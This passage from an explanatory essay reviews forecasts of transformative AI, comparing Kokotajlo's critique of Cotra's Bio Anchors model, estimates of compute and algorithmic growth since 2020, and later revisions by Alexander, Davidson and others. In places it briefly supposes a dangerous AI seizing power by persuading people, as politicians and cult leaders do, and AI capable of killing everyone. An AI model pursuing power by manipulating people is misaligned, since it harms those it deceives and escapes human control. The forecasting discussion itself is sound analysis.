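A different commenter argued that the essay underestimated the compute needed, at least for a system that could seize power. OmegaStar, the enlarged game-player, would practise on games that take thousands of actions to win. Winning a war might take billions, with far more to perceive at every step than in StarCraft. The commenter thought that each of these differences adds a few OOMs, bringing the total much closer to Cotra's. Adding three OOMs to Kokotajlo's rule of thumb gives 25% by +9 and 50% by +12, which matches Cotra's median.

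Kokotajlo replied that practice on many short games should teach a system much of what it needs to make long plans. He also thought that a dangerous AI wouldn't need to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and cult leaders do. The commenter thought these claims about robots and persuasion shortened the timeline more than the claim about long plans did. If so, the two disagreed more about how capable a system must be to count as dangerous than about learning. The commenter still found a strong case for "something crazy happening by 2030", and a weaker one for AI taking over by then.

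### Compute since 2020

In the comments under his essay, Kokotajlo also made a forecast that people can now partly check. He wrote that if +6 OOMs is enough with 2020's ideas, TAI will happen by 2030, and that if +8 is enough, it probably will too. He assumed compute would grow at something closer to the older rate of two OOMs a decade, with spending rising further as TAI came to seem near. He considered the very fast growth that OpenAI had documented for the 2010s unsustainable.

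Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and about 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Grok 4's total is about 1,600 times GPT-3's, which implies growth of more than fourfold a year. Developers rarely publish training compute for their newest models, so any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. A more cautious growth rate of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 would give about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or 3.6 OOMs more than GPT-3.

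Better methods raise effective compute too. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which measures an innovation by the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without it. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers compared language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their range was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

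At annual rates of 3.6-fold for physical compute and 3.0-fold for algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year, slightly more than one OOM. Over the six and a half years since GPT-3, that growth totals 6.7 OOMs, with 3.6 from larger training runs and 3.1 from better methods. Other rates give noticeably different totals.

| Assumed growth since mid-2020 | OOMs of effective compute by the end of 2026 |
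|---|---|
| 3.6× physical; methods halve the requirement every 14 months | 5.3 |
| 3.6× physical; methods gain 3.0× a year | 6.7 |
| 15× a year in total, Redwood Research's estimate | 7.6 |
| 3.6× physical; methods halve the requirement every 5 months | 8.3 |

Redwood Research's 15-fold rate is the author's own judgment, given in passing in a piece the author calls speculative. On the 6.7 estimate, the world passed +6 OOMs in the spring of 2026 and will pass +8 early in 2028. If TAI needs no more than +8 OOMs, the compute will be available well before Kokotajlo's deadline. If better methods aren't counted, the world won't reach +6 until about 2031.

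Much therefore depends on algorithmic progress, the part of the sum that researchers dispute. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Epoch AI's work implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. Those innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others reported in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which has a modest advantage in small models and a very large one in big models.

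If the value of an innovation depends on the size of the training run, the calculation can't use a single yearly rate. The 3.0-fold rate may also be too high for improvements since 2020 to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the largest gain in the historical record came from the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and which GPT-3 already used. On the other hand, Epoch AI measured only text prediction, so its estimate misses much of what developers have since gained by training models to reason and to use tools.

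That later training is also hard to account for when measuring physical compute. OpenAI said that its reasoning model o3 used ten times as much compute as its predecessor o1, and Redwood Research uses that comparison to estimate how much another OOM improves a model. Yet Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because OpenAI had put more effort into the training that follows pretraining. A better model can therefore take fewer total FLOP to train. It isn't obvious how much larger GPT-3 would have had to be to match such a model, or whether any size would have been enough, though the definition of effective compute depends on some size being enough.

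### What passing +6 does to the estimates

Suppose, for illustration, that the 6.7 estimate is right and that TAI has not arrived. Every possibility at or below +6 then drops out, and the rest scale up. On Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, 25 of the 100 points disappear. Of the 75 that remain, 55 lie between +7 and +12, so the chance that +12 is enough becomes

(80 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 73%.

His preferred even split has more to lose. It gives (80 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 67%.

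Cotra's distribution changes little. On her assumptions, the largest training run of 2031 would be worth a little over 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, or about +6, and her model gives a 10% chance of TAI by that year. Removing those 10 points lowers her 50% to 44%. The absence of TAI so far is weak evidence for her distribution over Kokotajlo's. She gave that outcome a 90% probability, against 75% on his rule of thumb and 60% on his even split, so it favours her distribution by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

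The same calculation makes major developments look more likely in the next few years, because the remaining probability falls on the increases in compute that come next. At one OOM a year, effective compute would pass +12 around the start of 2032. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and growth of 3.6-fold a year leads to almost exactly that figure. It is less clear whether spending, electricity and chip production could keep up that pace for another year or two, and algorithmic gains would also have to continue.

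It may also be too early to rule out every requirement up to +6. The world economy is still growing at around 3% a year, far below Cotra's 30%, but she allowed a couple of years between the training of an automated scientist and the transition it causes. A model trained in the spring of 2026 has had only months to cause one. With a two-year allowance, the record rules out requirements only up to about +4.6. If the 40 percentage points below +6 are evenly spread, 31 of them are removed, and Kokotajlo's even split ends at 71% instead of 67%.

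The coin game applies to this update as well. People have learned much more from six years of larger models than that TAI isn't here yet, and the other evidence may favor some of the remaining possibilities over others. For example, language-model agents that produce new mathematics are more likely if TAI needs +8 OOMs than if it needs +16. Including such evidence would raise the figure for +12 again, perhaps past the original 80%, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much.

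## Which assumption made Bio Anchors late, and who is credited now

Kokotajlo disputed Cotra's estimate of how much compute TAI needs. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the main error was instead in her estimate of algorithmic progress. He agrees that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but he thinks Cotra was about right on the compute requirement and close on spending and the price of compute. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured a factor of 3.0. Multiplying the growth factors together, Alexander estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and he says Cotra expected 3.6-fold. If he is right, Kokotajlo was correct that the forecast was too late, but the largest error was in an input his essay did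 not challenge.

### A rate taken from image classifiers

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress, less than into any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched the accuracy of the oldest, AlexNet, and recorded the compute this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. They also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves optimisation problems. Cotra also relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's interpretation of an older study of six fields, which he read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

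She then chose slower rates than most of these. Researchers can tune an image classifier directly against its benchmark, but progress towards a transformative model has to come indirectly because no such model exists yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. For these reasons, her forecast used halving times ranging from two years on the medium-horizon anchor to three and a half on the lifetime anchor.

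Her caution explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year, so even the unadjusted figure falls well short of 3.0. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while many remained to be found at the frontier of AI. A reader of his post, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that Hernandez and Brown, Cotra's own source, had also reported much faster progress, with halving times of between 25 days and six months, mainly on harder tasks.

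That matters for another dispute under the post. One commenter suspected that Cotra, without meaning to deceive, had been drawn towards a date that sounded reasonable, and would have adjusted some other input if this one had come out higher. Alexander replied that she had little choice because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So she had other ways to reach an earlier date, though this doesn't establish that social pressure had any effect.

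Alexander credits two critics with noticing early that the assumption about algorithmic progress was weak. The blogger nostalgebraist remarked in passing that it relied on a single paper about image classifiers, although his main complaint was about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also shared the complaint that Cotra used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

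### The rate and the ceiling

Alexander's figure for the growth Cotra expected, 3.6-fold a year, is doubtful. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take less than 22 years, which would have put her median in the early 2040s. In the long run, she assumed that spending would grow 1.4-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.3-fold and, on the medium-horizon anchor, the efficiency of methods 1.4-fold, which together give about 2.6-fold. Alexander's comparison also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone, so he may have used one number for both. Cotra assumed much faster growth in spending up to 2025, however, and her forecast for that year was close. Her budget and price imply a largest training run of 4×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5×10^26.

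Alexander also doesn't discuss Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress, which was a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms would reach that cap in 2040 at her rate of progress, or in 2026 if they improved threefold a year. Either way, the median requirement falls from 10^35 to 10^32 FLOP and stays there, and on her other assumptions nobody can afford a run that large until about 2048. Raising the rate without raising the cap therefore doesn't change the date on this anchor.

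If the ceiling is removed from the same calculation, the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2033. That supports Alexander's claim that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress would almost have been enough, provided the measured rate continues for years beyond the limit Cotra set. If physical compute also keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the date is another year or two earlier.

The correction also makes Kokotajlo's objection less important. On Cotra's assumptions, raising the answer to Question Two from 50% to 80% brings the median forward by about ten years. If methods improve threefold a year without a ceiling, the same change brings it forward by less than two years. Each order of magnitude then takes only about 16 months to cross, so an error in the requirement shifts the date much less.

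### What moved Davidson's model to 2030

Alexander took his measured rates from a 2025 assessment of a different model, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, had added a feedback loop. As AI systems take over some research, chips and algorithms improve faster and investors spend more, which produces better AI systems. Davidson's median for TAI was 2043, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Alexander names the assessment's author as John Crox. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the author as "John C" and also reports that updated inputs give central estimates around 2030 instead of 2040.

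Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to reach the 2030 date, which Alexander presents as the result of putting in Epoch AI's growth rates. Raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute required from Davidson's central estimate of 10^36 FLOP, with the methods of the early 2020s, to about 2×10^32. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated from them using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more compute.

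The lower requirement alone gives 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. Crox then averaged three scenarios with different growth rates and got 2030. Crox calls the faster growth uncontroversial and the lower requirement more debatable. He attributes about half of the total shift to faster growth.

So the calculation Alexander relies on doesn't support his view that the compute requirement was about right. Crox cut the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, in the direction Kokotajlo had argued for. The size of the cut depends on the 2.5% figure, which is a judgement informed by tests and interviews with researchers. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

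### Was the compute requirement right?

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one is still unknown. Alexander's evidence is that Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it "subjectively feels" AI still has to go. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasters have assumed the link between the brain's compute and general AI without demonstrating it.

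Alexander also believes that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, which measures how long tasks can get, in the time they take a person, before AI systems usually fail at them. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they weren't transformative. But METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length concerns feedback during training. Her short-horizon anchor has a median of 10^31 FLOP, and on the estimate of 6.7 orders of magnitude since GPT-3, effective compute has reached only about 10^30, so the anchor is still untested. Developers train models largely on next-word prediction, where the horizon is very short, and those models can now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some evidence that training on short horizons can teach models to do much longer tasks, and so that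 Cotra's requirement was too high, though later training on longer tasks also contributed.

Schneider-Joseph raised a further problem, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have come out much the same twenty years earlier or later, so they are little help in judging machine learning in 2020. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. He had replied to Schneider-Joseph that Cotra also compared AI systems with animals by their number of neurons, which he hoped would partly avoid the problem. If her starting point was too high, the training requirement was wrong from the beginning. It is hard to tell from later models whether she made that error or underestimated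 algorithmic progress, because in either case models would be better than she expected for a given amount of physical compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had attacked Bio Anchors in 2021, rejects the search for one faulty input. He had argued that even a modest new technique within deep learning could undo Cotra's calculation. In a reply to Alexander, he gave the examples of training models to reason through reinforcement learning and letting them use more compute while answering. Alexander had counted the second as a real change, but thought it was probably too small to explain much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. If Yudkowsky is right, the mistake was to treat progress as only lowering the cost of a fixed kind of training. His objection has some force, because it is hard to express reasoning models as a multiple of GPT-3's compute.

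### Kokotajlo's other changes

In December 2025 Yudkowsky started a discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed long timelines and low estimates of the danger from AI had governed Open Philanthropy's grants, and he invited people with better information to correct him.

During the discussion, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet when the report was new and changing each input to the value he thought more accurate. He got a median of about 2030, ten years earlier than the date in his essay, which came from changing only the training requirement. Another participant quoted an older comment in which Kokotajlo summarised his disagreements with the report. He thought Cotra's distribution should start lower, and he also worried that algorithmic progress might move it down faster than she projected. So he had noticed the input that Alexander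 blames, though he left it out of the essay. He didn't give the values that produced the 2030 median, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

A critic in the thread asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that he had started from intuition and chosen inputs to match, since the same model could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition was still central to his own forecasts.

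Kokotajlo also sees his later work as building on Cotra's. One participant recalled a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines and described himself as standing on her shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed this view. Another found this "quite weird", because so little of his later models seemed to come from hers. Yudkowsky couldn't imagine anyone building something sound on Bio Anchors, and said he would probably also reject arguments for *short* timelines that depended on it.

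The disagreement is partly about what counts as building on a model. Kokotajlo kept the method of comparing available compute with required compute, but replaced many of the numbers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, places Bio Anchors in a line of compute-based forecasts that began with Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted general AI by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040.

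Rohin Shah, who had doubted that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, offered another explanation in the thread. He thinks Bio Anchors was late mainly because it left out the help that AI systems give to AI research before TAI arrives. Davidson's model later added this. Alexander disagrees, because the addition moved the median only from 2053 to 2043 and that help had barely begun by early 2026. They are partly explaining different things, since Alexander wants to know why AI improved faster than expected between 2020 and 2025, while Shah's explanation is mostly about the years still to come.

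### Credit and current forecasts

The clearest credit to Kokotajlo came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who oversaw its work on AI risk until 2022. In 2021 Karnofsky had given TAI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. In the December 2025 thread he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. He singled out a comment Kokotajlo had made in an earlier exchange between them and wrote that Kokotajlo had been "more correct". He was crediting Kokotajlo with being closer on the timing and didn't endorse any particular account of the training requirement. Karnofsky also defended his earlier decisions, on the grounds that he had already considered a chance of 10% or more by 2036 reason enough for urgent work.

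By 2022 Cotra had revised her own forecast to a median of 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In November 2023 she compared forecasts with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, in a LessWrong dialogue about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely. In early 2026, by one reader's account of a discussion in the *New York Times*, Cotra thought general AI very likely within ten years but expected limited effects by 2030.

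| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 4 years away |
| Cotra | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 13 years away |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | 40 years away |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |

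Kokotajlo's dates have since moved later. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, he and his co-authors described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of that pace. It gives Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding as 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s. Automating coding is also a lower bar than automating 99% of remote jobs, which Kokotajlo had expected by about 2027.

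Some participants in the December 2025 thread thought it too early to declare Cotra wrong. One compared her with Yudkowsky, whose offhand remarks implied that AI capable of killing everyone would arrive between 2028 and 2030. This participant estimated Cotra's equivalent date at about 2056, so Yudkowsky would prove closer than Cotra if such AI arrived before 2037, which the participant thought about 55% likely. Another pointed out that Cotra had defined TAI by its effect on economic growth. By that definition, this participant still considered 2050 a reasonable median and personally expected TAI around 2045.
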